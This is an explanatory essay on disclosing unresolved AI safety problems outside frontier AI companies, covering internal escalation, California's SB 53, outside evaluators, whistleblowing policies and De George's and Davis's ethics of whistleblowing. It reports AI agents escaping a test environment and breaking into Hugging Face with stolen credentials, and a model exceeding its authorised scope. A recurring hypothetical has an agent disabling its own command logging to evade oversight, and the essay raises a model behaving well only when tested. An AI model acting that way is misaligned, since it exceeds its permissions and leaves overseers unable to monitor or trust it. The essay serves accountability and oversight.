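# Disclosing an AI Safety Problem Outside the Company When Internal Oversight Has Not Resolved It

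## What does it mean to take an AI safety problem outside the company?

External disclosure means giving people outside an AI company information about a possible danger in one of its systems so that they can judge it and act. The companies concerned are mostly frontier developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They see a model before anyone else does, keep the records of how it behaved in training and testing, and are the first to decide what to do when something looks wrong. A company's internal oversight consists of the people and groups who judge warnings about such dangers, including safety teams, advisory groups, executives and the board. External disclosure becomes an issue when internal oversight has received a warning and has not dealt with it.

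Outsiders have few ways to learn about a safety problem unless someone inside the company discloses it. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that details about the technology and its risks have come mainly from the companies that build it. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had escaped a test environment and used login details they had stolen to break into Hugging Face, a hub where developers share models (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press, 2026). Since then OpenAI and Anthropic have both agreed to let independent evaluators, outside organisations that test models or review safety practices, place staff inside the company.

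### One problem, from detection to decision

Suppose an engineer finds that the log of an agent's work stops halfway through a task because the agent switched off the software that records its commands, then carried on working. This becomes a flagged problem once the engineer files a report. A flagged problem is a behaviour, capability or safeguard failure of an AI system that someone has formally reported as a possible danger. A casual remark doesn't count, because it is hard to show later that a company ignored a warning nobody wrote down.

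Someone on the safety team then triages the report, checking whether the team can reproduce the behaviour, how much harm it could do, whether customers already use the model, and who is responsible for fixing it. If that person disagrees, or has no authority to delay a release, the problem goes to someone with more authority. This is called escalation, and it can reach the chief executive or the board.

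California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 requires frontier developers to give certain employees a reasonable way to report dangers anonymously inside the company. According to Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, the developer must also update the employee who made the report every month on the investigation, and share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least quarterly, except any officer or director accused in the report.

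At the end of the path somebody decides. The company may fix the problem, say by moving the recording software to a machine that the agent cannot reach and then repeating the test. Or it may accept the risk and give its reasons: the agent only ever runs in an isolated environment, a named executive has accepted what danger remains, and any plan to connect the agent to the internet reopens the question. Both of these resolve the problem. A flagged problem is unresolved if any of the following holds:

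- The deadline for a decision has passed and nobody has decided.
- Someone has decided but has given no reasons.
- The company has promised a fix and has not made it by the promised date.

This test concerns the company's process, so an engineer who gets a prompt, reasoned answer and thinks it wrong does not have an unresolved problem in this sense. An outsider can apply the test by looking at dates and documents, without settling the technical argument. However, a company can pass with bad reasons. A reasoned decision that is dangerously mistaken may still justify going outside, but the complaint is then about the company's judgement, and the person making it has to show more than a missed date.

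The test also needs a deadline set before the dispute starts. Monthly status updates can't replace it, because a company can keep sending them without making a decision.

### Legibility

Outsiders often need to know more than that a problem exists before they can act on it. Their ability to act depends on legibility, which is how well they can understand and check what a system did and how the company responded. In the engineer's case, a highly legible disclosure would include the log, the test that reproduces the behaviour, and a dated record of who decided what. A sentence in a blog post about "an issue with monitoring" would give readers almost nothing to check.

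Legibility also depends on who the outsider is. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between what evaluators understand about a frontier company's systems and what the company itself understands. The evaluators then pass evidence and conclusions on to the public, which sees much less. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but before publication Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a response reprinted by ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder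 Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder for others to check, but defended them, saying the details would help other developers go faster.

METR was assessing a trend there rather than a flagged problem, but there would be the same gap in a disclosure. Even full access doesn't guarantee an answer. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were uncertain too.

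### Routine publication, mandatory reports and leaks

Companies regularly tell outsiders about safety without disclosing an unresolved problem. A developer that releases a model usually publishes a report on the model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), SB 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish transparency reports and a framework for handling catastrophic risk. Companies publish such documents when they release a product or reach a set date, and they choose the wording. The documents can easily omit a problem on which the company has not made up its mind.

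Incident reports are different because an event triggers them. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated authority that a qualifying incident has occurred. Under SB 53, a large developer has 15 days from discovery to report, and less if lives are in imminent danger, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Because the deadline runs from discovery, the company must report a qualifying incident regardless of whether its safety committee has met or what the committee concluded.

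But many flagged problems are not incidents. The agent that switched off its own recording harmed nobody, so far as anyone knows. The Frontier Model Forum holds that near-misses and warning signs will often fall below the threshold for a formal report, and that voluntary sharing suits them better. It argues that broad definitions would overwhelm regulators with reports and discourage companies from sharing early signals. The argument has some merit, though the Forum's members are the companies that would have to file the reports. Public databases have not covered these problems either. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) noted that the AI Incident Database, which had more than 2,000 reports at the time, covered tangible harms from deployed systems and did not track near-misses or anticipated risks.

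Last-resort disclosure is for problems that internal oversight has not resolved, that no law compels the company to report, and that no scheduled publication will cover. It is a last resort only if the person disclosing has exhausted the internal routes, or if those routes are clearly futile or too slow. The law does not always require people to try internal routes first. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), which protects people who report breaches of Union law, directs member states to encourage internal reporting first where the organisation can deal with the breach effectively and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation. But it also allows the reporter to go directly to an outside authority.

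An anonymous leak may contain the same facts as a last-resort disclosure, but its recipients often cannot ask the source a follow-up question or tell whether the company had a fair chance to respond, and they may receive hazardous details that nobody has screened. Anonymity itself is not the difference, since SB 53 provides for anonymous reports inside the company. Some employees still see a leak as their best option. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) cites an anonymous survey in which one AI worker thought that an anonymous approach to journalists might work best for urgent and significant concerns, but would have preferred a structured channel. People inside a company can also disagree about which outside contacts it has authorised. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 say that they coordinated their outside contacts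 with board members and executives (Engadget, *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*), while OpenAI says that they broke its rules on sensitive information.

### Who can disclose

The company is the natural party to disclose the problem because it has the logs, understands the system, can waive its own confidentiality, and can repair the fault while reporting it. Kolt and colleagues list what holds developers back: rivals may exploit commercially sensitive details, the company's reputation may suffer, the admission may increase its legal liability, and no developer wants to run these risks while its competitors keep quiet. They also warn that a duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously.

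A board, or its safety committee, can overrule the executives and order a disclosure, but it depends heavily on those executives for information. An outside evaluator can supply some of what they leave out. In November 2026, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, agreed to a six-week assessment of OpenAI's alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives Transluce's complete, unredacted findings.

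An evaluator's contract determines what it can tell others. Transluce keeps editorial control of its public report, but OpenAI may request redactions, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce found dangerous behaviour in such a model, the board committee would learn of it, but Transluce could not tell the public. METR has wider rights at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, though it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly question. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers need the company's approval to publish anything.

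Employees are often the first to know about a problem, but they cannot waive the company's confidentiality, and the law protects them unevenly. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the act protects every employee who reports a violation of it, but protects those who report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law only if they are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These protections are part of California's labour code, so they cover only people whose employment contracts fall under Californian law. The California Legislature also provided for a mechanism through which any member of the public can report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

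### Who can receive a disclosure, and what they can do with it

A regulator or public prosecutor may have the legal power to demand documents, impose penalties or go to court. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general describing the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". A report to a regulator does not have to become public. The California Legislature exempted critical incident reports and reports by covered employees from the state's public records law, but it allowed officials to share them with the governor, lawmakers, the federal government and appropriate state agencies.

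Government AI institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, have more technical skill than legal power. They can test a model, consult specialists elsewhere in government and advise on standards. Kolt and colleagues say a government recipient needs four things: enough security to protect the information, the expertise to understand it, the authority and resources to respond, and independence. Few bodies have all four, so there is reason to send a cyber problem to a cyber agency and a biological one to a biosecurity agency. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a mechanism for receiving reports does not by itself create the capacity to act on them.

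As far as its contract permits, an independent evaluator can try to reproduce the problem and say publicly whether the company's account is accurate, but it cannot force anyone to do anything.

An affected third party has the most immediate use for a disclosure. A company in Hugging Face's position can revoke stolen credentials, search its own logs and warn its users. To do this, it needs to know what the agents accessed and when, but very little about how the developer trained them.

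Other developers who learn of the problem can check whether their own models have the same flaw. Member firms of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share information on vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Recipients may use this information only for the safety and security purposes listed in the agreement. Kolt and colleagues propose a stricter exchange in which only developers that contribute information receive any.

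Journalists and the public can pressure a company, which may make it act when nothing else has, but they can rarely fix the problem themselves. Publication is also irreversible and reaches people who would misuse the details.

### The organisation that must disclose is the one that has stalled

Every route outside depends on the company in some way. The company holds the evidence, drafts the employee's confidentiality agreement and negotiates the evaluator's contract. Thirteen current and former AI company employees wrote in a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns "except to the very companies that may be failing to address these issues" (quoted by Wilson and colleagues). Evaluators who work on site still partly depend on the company. Apollo Research, one of four organisations that OpenAI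 admitted in November 2026, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company has not pre-approved, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

The disagreement that blocks the internal decision tends to block disclosure as well. An executive who will not say whether the disabled recording software matters is unlikely to sign a letter telling a regulator that it does. Letting the most worried employee decide does not solve this, because that person may have seen only part of the evidence and may misjudge which details are dangerous to release. Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers commit in advance to reporting and back the commitment with a deposit,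 which they get back gradually as they report in good faith. This is attractive because a company makes the commitment before it knows which problem it will have to disclose.

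## How does internal escalation work, and why does it stall?

An employee who finds a dangerous behaviour in an AI system can consult two kinds of company document. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for, what it will do about them and who decides, and it deals mostly with models approaching release. A whistleblowing policy deals mostly with the people who report wrongdoing or danger, including how they report it and how the company will protect them from punishment. The engineer whose agent switched off its own recording software may find that neither document specifies who must respond to a report, or by when.

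### From report to decision at OpenAI

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, a potential safety incident can surface through employee reports, automated monitoring, user complaints, or questions from regulators and the press. Staff then follow an internal response plan to decide whether the event counts as an incident, how severe it is and which teams to notify. Response teams look for the cause, contain the damage and work on a longer-term fix. The company also checks whether the law requires it to report the incident and whether it should otherwise communicate with outsiders.

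Decisions about releasing a model follow a separate path. Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends the safeguards a model needs. Top management can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. OpenAI was rewriting this framework in August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a post from 18 November 2026, still mentions the advisory group and the committee, but only in loose terms. For example, staff "may" review their determinations with the advisory group, so an employee can't tell from the post whether a given problem will reach either body.

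In its governance framework, OpenAI promises to publish important changes within 30 days, to reassess the whole framework at least once a year, and to consider every six months whether the safety report on its most capable models needs an update. The framework sets no deadline for deciding what to do about an employee's report, and it does not provide for an unresolved report to go to anyone outside the company after a set time.

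OpenAI does set a deadline for automated alerts. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, it extended its monitoring of models that use software tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that classifiers watch the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to bypass safeguards. Likely violations of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

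If the monitor catches the agent disabling its recorder and flags this as a likely violation, the work stops unless someone can explain it within half an hour. But if the engineer finds the gap in the log a week later and files a report, the agent can keep running until someone decides to stop it.

### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve developers' frameworks as of that December. Anthropic's (version 2.2) and Google DeepMind's (version 3.0) both used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards. Both also included conditions for halting a model's deployment and development. These conditions can change quickly. Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its policy in February 2026 and, as Semafor reported that month, dropped its pledge to pause development whenever safeguards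 were inadequate.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind differed on whether a named executive is responsible for risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that Anthropic was the only one of twelve companies to document such a position in detail. It lists three others that mention a related role, and Google DeepMind is not among them. This matters because an employee can ask a named officer for an answer.

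For large developers, California's monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors add a minimum, but no deadline for a decision.

### How outside assessors score the arrangements

Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They supported each score with a quotation and their reasoning, and suggested an improvement. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34% and Cohere's lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

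They also calculated that a company matching the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54% overall. The median company fell furthest behind this hypothetical one in governance, which covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

| Area | Median score | Score if a company matched the best on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
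| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The companies' low governance scores are hard to excuse, because good governance doesn't depend on unsolved science. A developer can appoint a risk officer or let internal auditors check its decisions even if it doesn't know how to measure whether a model is deceptive. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final say or a veto.

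METR found accountability provisions in all twelve policies, a much better result than SaferAI's scores suggest, but it recorded only whether each policy addressed the subject, which a company can do in a sentence about board oversight. SaferAI's scores involve subjective judgement and measure written commitments, which may be better or worse than what staff actually do. They also predate OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 and Anthropic's rewrite, so they are a poor guide to how the companies rank now.

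The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies more broadly in its AI Safety Index. Stelling and colleagues count 33 indicators in six areas, many of them about conduct outside the frameworks. One covers the quality of whistleblowing policies. In the summer 2025 edition, the institute noted that it could not neutrally assess the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral because those companies had not published them.

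### The campaign to publish whistleblowing policies

*Call on AI Companies* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in AI, addresses that gap. The initiative found that five of the six companies it looked at did not publish their whistleblowing policies. It asked for two levels of openness. At the first, a company publishes its whole policy, including whom it protects, what they can report, who investigates and how long each step takes. At the second, the company also publishes results, including how many reports it received and resolved, how many people complained of retaliation, and whether staff know about the system and trust it. Outsiders would learn much more about stalling from the second level, since a company can publish an excellent procedure and then leave every report unanswered.

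Two dozen organisations signed, including Transparency International and the Government Accountability Project, along with academics such as Stuart Russell and Lawrence Lessig. SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute also signed, so the critics of these arrangements are not fully independent of one another.

OpenAI had published its policy in October 2024, after a public row over its restrictive non-disclosure agreements. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* described the policy as general and short on specific guarantees. It also saw a conflict of interest, because complaints go through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company against them. Transformer reported in December 2025 that Anthropic was about to become the second major AI company to publish its policy. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent, did not answer Transformer's questions about doing the same.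 The initiative's founder, Karl Koch, said one company, which he would not name, had responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter.

The initiative also interviewed current and former insiders, and reports that many did not know, understand or trust their company's system. One was uncomfortable asking about the procedure. Another expected subtle consequences rather than dismissal for using it. The initiative doesn't say how many people it interviewed, and people who talk to a whistleblowing charity are probably more worried than their colleagues. Still, an employee who is afraid to ask how to file a report will probably not file one.

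### Do people try the internal route first?

Many whistleblowers try to address their concern internally first, at least in finance. The AI Whistleblower Initiative cites data from the whistleblower programme of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. About three quarters of award recipients had first tried to address their concern inside their organisation, though the initiative gives no year for the figure. A Transformer reporter who has worked with many whistleblowers describes a similar pattern. They usually raise a concern informally more than once, then try the official channel, and turn to the press only when both have failed.

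The figure is good evidence against the idea that people who go outside are typically disloyal or impatient, but it doesn't measure how well internal channels work. The SEC pays awards only when someone's information leads to a successful enforcement action, so the count leaves out everyone whose employer fixed the problem, everyone who gave up, and everyone whose complaint to the SEC led to no enforcement action. Three quarters of award recipients could have tried internal channels first whether those channels solved 99% of the concerns employees raised or only 5%.

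It also concerns breaches of securities law. An accountant who finds false invoices can name the rule that someone broke, whereas an engineer who finds a worrying log often can't. The initiative still expects AI staff to go to their colleagues first, because research depends on discussion and many AI concerns are less clear-cut than fraud. This is plausible, but it is still a prediction.

### The person who decides also wants the launch

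OpenAI's advisory group makes recommendations, and its top management decides. The same managers are responsible for revenue, competition with other developers and the release date. They may weigh all this honestly and still find it easier to ask for one more test than to cancel a launch. A warning can therefore stall without anyone rejecting it, if the answer arrives after the release.

David Robinson saw this pressure firsthand at OpenAI, where he worked for three and a half years before resigning in October 2026. He helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*. In an essay for The Atlantic, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", he wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he believes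 is needed. He objected mainly to "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards as problems emerge. Where this practice is normal, an open safety question is a weak reason to delay a launch, because everyone expects to deal with it later.

Robinson wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning, so that one human error cannot cause a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* adds that he felt he should have stayed and fought to change the company's thinking, but found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving.

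OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also said that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring, according to Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*. OpenAI did pause training in August 2026, when it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. But these pauses followed a public break-in, and Robinson's complaint is about how the company behaves as it prepares for an ordinary launch. Robinson knew the process from the inside, but he describes the problem as cultural, so his essay is better evidence of general pressure than of any particular warning that managers left unanswered.

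Chief executives can also treat a concern as none of the staff's business. When OpenAI employees objected to the company's Pentagon contracts, Sam Altman told them that they might approve of one military operation and disapprove of another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that", according to a New Yorker profile quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. That dispute was about who uses the technology, which a company's leaders have a fair claim to decide. The same answer would be much harder to defend if an employee had found a fault in the model.

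### The problem does not fit a threshold

Frameworks require certain actions when a model crosses a threshold, so a report carries more weight if it shows that a model has crossed one. OpenAI's governance framework sorts the risk of losing control of a model into three tiers. A model in the second tier can "reliably evade detection" across various evaluation methods, and can exploit gaps in monitoring if it has an incentive to. The engineer's agent evaded its recorder once, but finding out whether it could do so reliably would take many more runs, and someone has to approve the time. OpenAI also calls most of these tiers exploratory and expects them to change.

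Some problems had no threshold. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025, it made biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement capabilities "tracked" categories, which have defined danger levels. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) lists "undermining safeguards" as a research category, one that did not yet meet the criteria for tracking. A report about an agent that disables its own recorder would have fallen under this research category, so staff could have taken it seriously, but no defined danger level would have forced a decision.

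Companies can also change their thresholds. Fortune (2025) reported that the same revision could allow OpenAI to release a model posing "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one, whereas OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". Someone who flags a problem under such a rule may have to argue about what competitors have done as well as about the model. Vague thresholds are common across the industry. Every company in the SaferAI study scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept.

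### Nobody owns the fix

Suppose everyone agrees that the disabled recorder is a serious problem. The research team trained the agent, the infrastructure team runs the recording software, and a product team is waiting for the model. Moving the recorder to another machine would take the infrastructure team two weeks and benefit another team's project. The safety team that filed the report can't order the work. Each group can truthfully say it is waiting for another, and the report stays open even though no one opposes it.

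This is reasoning about how large organisations behave, and no public case shows an AI safety report stalling in exactly this way. Reorganisations make such a stall more likely. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor. Three months earlier, OpenAI had named the Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to its governance framework. The new groups may do the work just as well, but anyone with an open report needs to know which group is now responsible for it.

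### The evidence is open to dispute

A single strange log rarely proves much. Colleagues may suspect a software bug or an unrealistic test, or they may fail to reproduce the behaviour. A later clean result doesn't always settle the question either, because a model may recognise the test and behave well for that reason. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that Robinson raises this possibility in his essay. Both sides can then ask for more evidence indefinitely.

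Whether a technical disagreement stalls a report depends on what the company does while it is unresolved. OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold because it could not rule this out, without direct evidence that it had. The 30-minute rule for alerts also leads to more caution when there is doubt. In both cases, a long technical argument delays the company, which gives it a reason to settle the question. If the employee must prove the danger first, the company can carry on while there is doubt, and a scientific disagreement can block a report as effectively as a refusal.

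### The board hears one side

The clearest documented case of a board not being told about problems is from OpenAI in 2023. Before the board briefly removed Altman that year, it found that he "had not been forthcoming with them about a range of issues", according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, which summarises an Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees. One issue was a breach of the protocols of the Deployment Safety Board, which reviewed releases. The board eventually found out, but discovery is a poor safeguard if it may take months when a release takes only days.

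OpenAI has since changed some of this. Altman left the board's safety committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, became its chair. The committee is also due to receive Transluce's unredacted findings on OpenAI's alignment tests, but it won't learn of an employee's unrelated report unless someone passes that on too. California's requirement of quarterly reports to directors helps with this, though a wait of up to three months is too long if the model ships next week.

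### When review did stop a release: GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal oversight sometimes stops a planned release. OpenAI had planned a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its flagship model, in October 2026. In late September it shelved the release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI later cited Astra as an example of holding back a model when the company needs more time to meet its safety standards.

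This delay is strong evidence that commercial pressure does not always prevail. A flagship release is among the most expensive things an AI company can postpone, and OpenAI postponed this one because of the model's behaviour, which is harder to measure than a capability. But the circumstances favoured caution, because OpenAI was under close public scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack and would have found it very hard to explain a second escape by a model known to exceed its limits.

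The problem also surfaced at a point where somebody had to make a decision. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model can move from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. If the reviewers are not satisfied, the model stays where it is, so leaving the question open delays the launch. When an employee finds a problem between two reviews, or in a model that is already in use, nobody is under the same pressure to decide. The engineer with the incomplete log would do well to find out when the next review is and get the report to the reviewers before then. If the model has already passed its last review, the engineer needs someone with the authority to switch it off to set a date for a decision.

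## When is it right to go outside?

If the deadline for a decision passes without one, the engineer still has an unresolved problem, but that alone doesn't mean they should tell anyone outside. Business ethicists have debated this choice for decades, usually imagining an employee who reveals a danger against managers' wishes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Business Ethics*, many of them assume that whistleblowing needs a justification because employees owe their firm some loyalty. Others see a job as an exchange of labour for money that creates no such duty. Even if they're right, the engineer has probably signed a confidentiality agreement, and a mistaken warning can hurt innocent people.

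### De George's five conditions

The philosopher Richard De George proposed the best-known test while discussing the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire when another vehicle hit it from behind. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces the test in De George's own words. As a "rule of thumb", engineers and other workers in large corporations may go public about the safety of a product if:

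1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. They have told their superiors about their concern.
3. Their immediate superiors have not dealt with it, and they have exhausted the other channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

They have a duty to go public if two more conditions hold:

4. They have documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that they are right and the company's policy is wrong.
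5. They have strong evidence that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

De George's conditions rest on the idea that a duty to prevent harm can outweigh loyalty to an employer if the harm is great enough. The first condition sets how great the harm must be. The next two give managers a chance to fix the problem before an employee goes outside the company. The last two protect the employee, because he doesn't think people must sacrifice their careers for a disclosure that will probably achieve nothing.

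Read literally, the first condition excludes most flagged problems in AI, because it covers only harm that a product *will* do. The agent that switched off its own recorder, for example, may never harm anyone. It makes more sense to weigh both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

The third condition is also too strict for emergencies. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a version that requires only as many internal steps as are reasonable given the danger to others and to the employee's own safety. The engineer doesn't have to wait for next month's board meeting if the model ships on Friday.

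De George's fourth condition, documented evidence, seems to be in the wrong place. He requires it only for a duty to go public, so an employee could be permitted to go public on a hunch. A false warning about an AI model can seriously harm other people, so going public should be permissible only with some evidence.

The fifth condition can excuse silence when someone should speak out. Santa Clara University's *Occidental Engineering Case Study Part 7* criticizes a similarly cautious test, arguing that if a nuclear plant were almost certain to melt down, an engineer should risk their job for even a chance of preventing it. It argues that this is unfair to the engineer, who did not cause the danger, but that silence would be more unfair to the public.

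### Davis's objections and the complicity theory

Michael Davis, another philosopher, argued that tests like De George's don't fit what we know about actual whistleblowers. He described three mismatches, which he called paradoxes.

- **Burden.** The test treats the whistleblower like a passer-by who can prevent harm at little cost, but the cost is often severe. Tyler Shultz, who reported the blood-testing company Theranos to a regulator, and his family spent hundreds of thousands of dollars dealing with its lawyers.
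- **Missing harm.** Many people reveal lies or fraud that threaten no serious physical harm, or harm that is already over.
- **Failure.** Whistleblowers rarely manage to prevent the harm, so under the fifth condition few of them had a duty to speak.

Defenders of De George reply that Davis misreads both the test and the famous cases. They have a point, since a disclosure can fail even when the person making it had good evidence that it would work. De George was also writing about dangerous products, so the fact that his conditions fit accounting fraud badly is a weak objection.

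In a passage quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*, Davis's own theory derives the duty to blow the whistle "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm", so the disclosure doesn't have to succeed. On his account, people must reveal what they learned through their work if they belong to the organisation voluntarily, if they correctly and justifiably believe it is doing serious wrong, and if their work will contribute to that wrong unless they speak.

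Suppose the AI company falsely assures customers that it records everything its agents do, and the engineer maintains those agents. The engineer's work then supports that assurance, so Davis would probably see a duty to speak even if no one is in danger. If the company instead tells everyone about the gap in its records and sincerely thinks the risk is small, Davis's theory gives the engineer much less guidance, because the company may be making an honest mistake, even if a dangerous one.

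The theory also covers only current insiders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this excludes people whom most of us would call whistleblowers, such as Jeffrey Wigand, who exposed the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. An engineer could escape complicity by resigning, but resigning would not protect the people the agent might harm.

### Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

Davis tested his theory on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between the rockets' segments. In *Telecon Meeting*, Boisjoly recalls inspecting hardware in January 1985 from what was then the coldest launch and finding that a large amount of hot gas had blown past the seals.

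On 31 July 1985 Boisjoly wrote to Thiokol's vice president of engineering that a joint failure could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order" and kill people. His boss stamped the memo "company private", according to the Online Ethics Center's *Pre-Disaster Background*, and few people saw it until Boisjoly read it to a presidential commission the following February. Thiokol did respond to the memo by officially forming a team to work on the seals, and the team first met on 15 August.

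On 27 January 1986, the day before Challenger was due to launch, forecasters expected an overnight low of 18 °F (−8 °C). Thiokol's engineers recommended against launching below 53 °F (12 °C), and the company presented this to NASA by teleconference. *Engineering Practice and Engineering Ethics* recounts that NASA managers challenged the analysis and objected that Thiokol was in effect introducing new launch criteria on the eve of the flight. Thiokol then withdrew its objection. Allan McDonald, a Thiokol manager, later told the Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, that much of the temperature data was inconclusive because the next worst leak in a comparable joint had occurred at about the highest launch temperature. Challenger launched the next morning and broke apart, killing all seven people on board.

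Boisjoly did not go outside the chain of command that night. He says in *Professional Responsibility and Conduct* that he felt helpless once managers had ignored him.

De George's test would probably have allowed him to. The harm was grave and he had told his superiors. He had not gone to the board, but the relaxed version of the third condition would excuse that because only hours were left. Whether he had a duty is much less clear. An impartial observer might have found the data as inconclusive as NASA did, and a call to a newspaper would probably not have stopped the countdown. But the commission found that the NASA officials who made the final decision did not know Thiokol had first advised against launching. A call to one of them might have worked far better than going public. Whether the fifth condition is met therefore depends heavily on whom the discloser tells.

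Davis was more interested in what Boisjoly told the commission. The crew was already dead by then, so a duty to prevent their deaths can't easily explain a duty to testify. Complicity explains it better, because if Thiokol was giving investigators an incomplete account, Boisjoly's silence would have helped it do so. A defender of De George could answer that NASA meant to fly the shuttle again and that honest testimony could protect the next crew. I think both explanations of why Boisjoly was right to speak are plausible.

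Boisjoly writes that the engineers who had opposed the launch were punished in varying degrees for their testimony. Thiokol denied intending to punish anyone.

His best chance to go further was probably in the six months after his memo, when he still had time to go to Thiokol's board and then to senior people at NASA. But Thiokol had set up a team, so anyone applying the last-resort condition could have told him to let the team finish. An internal response can keep an employee waiting long after it has stopped reducing the danger.

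### Disclosure as part of the job

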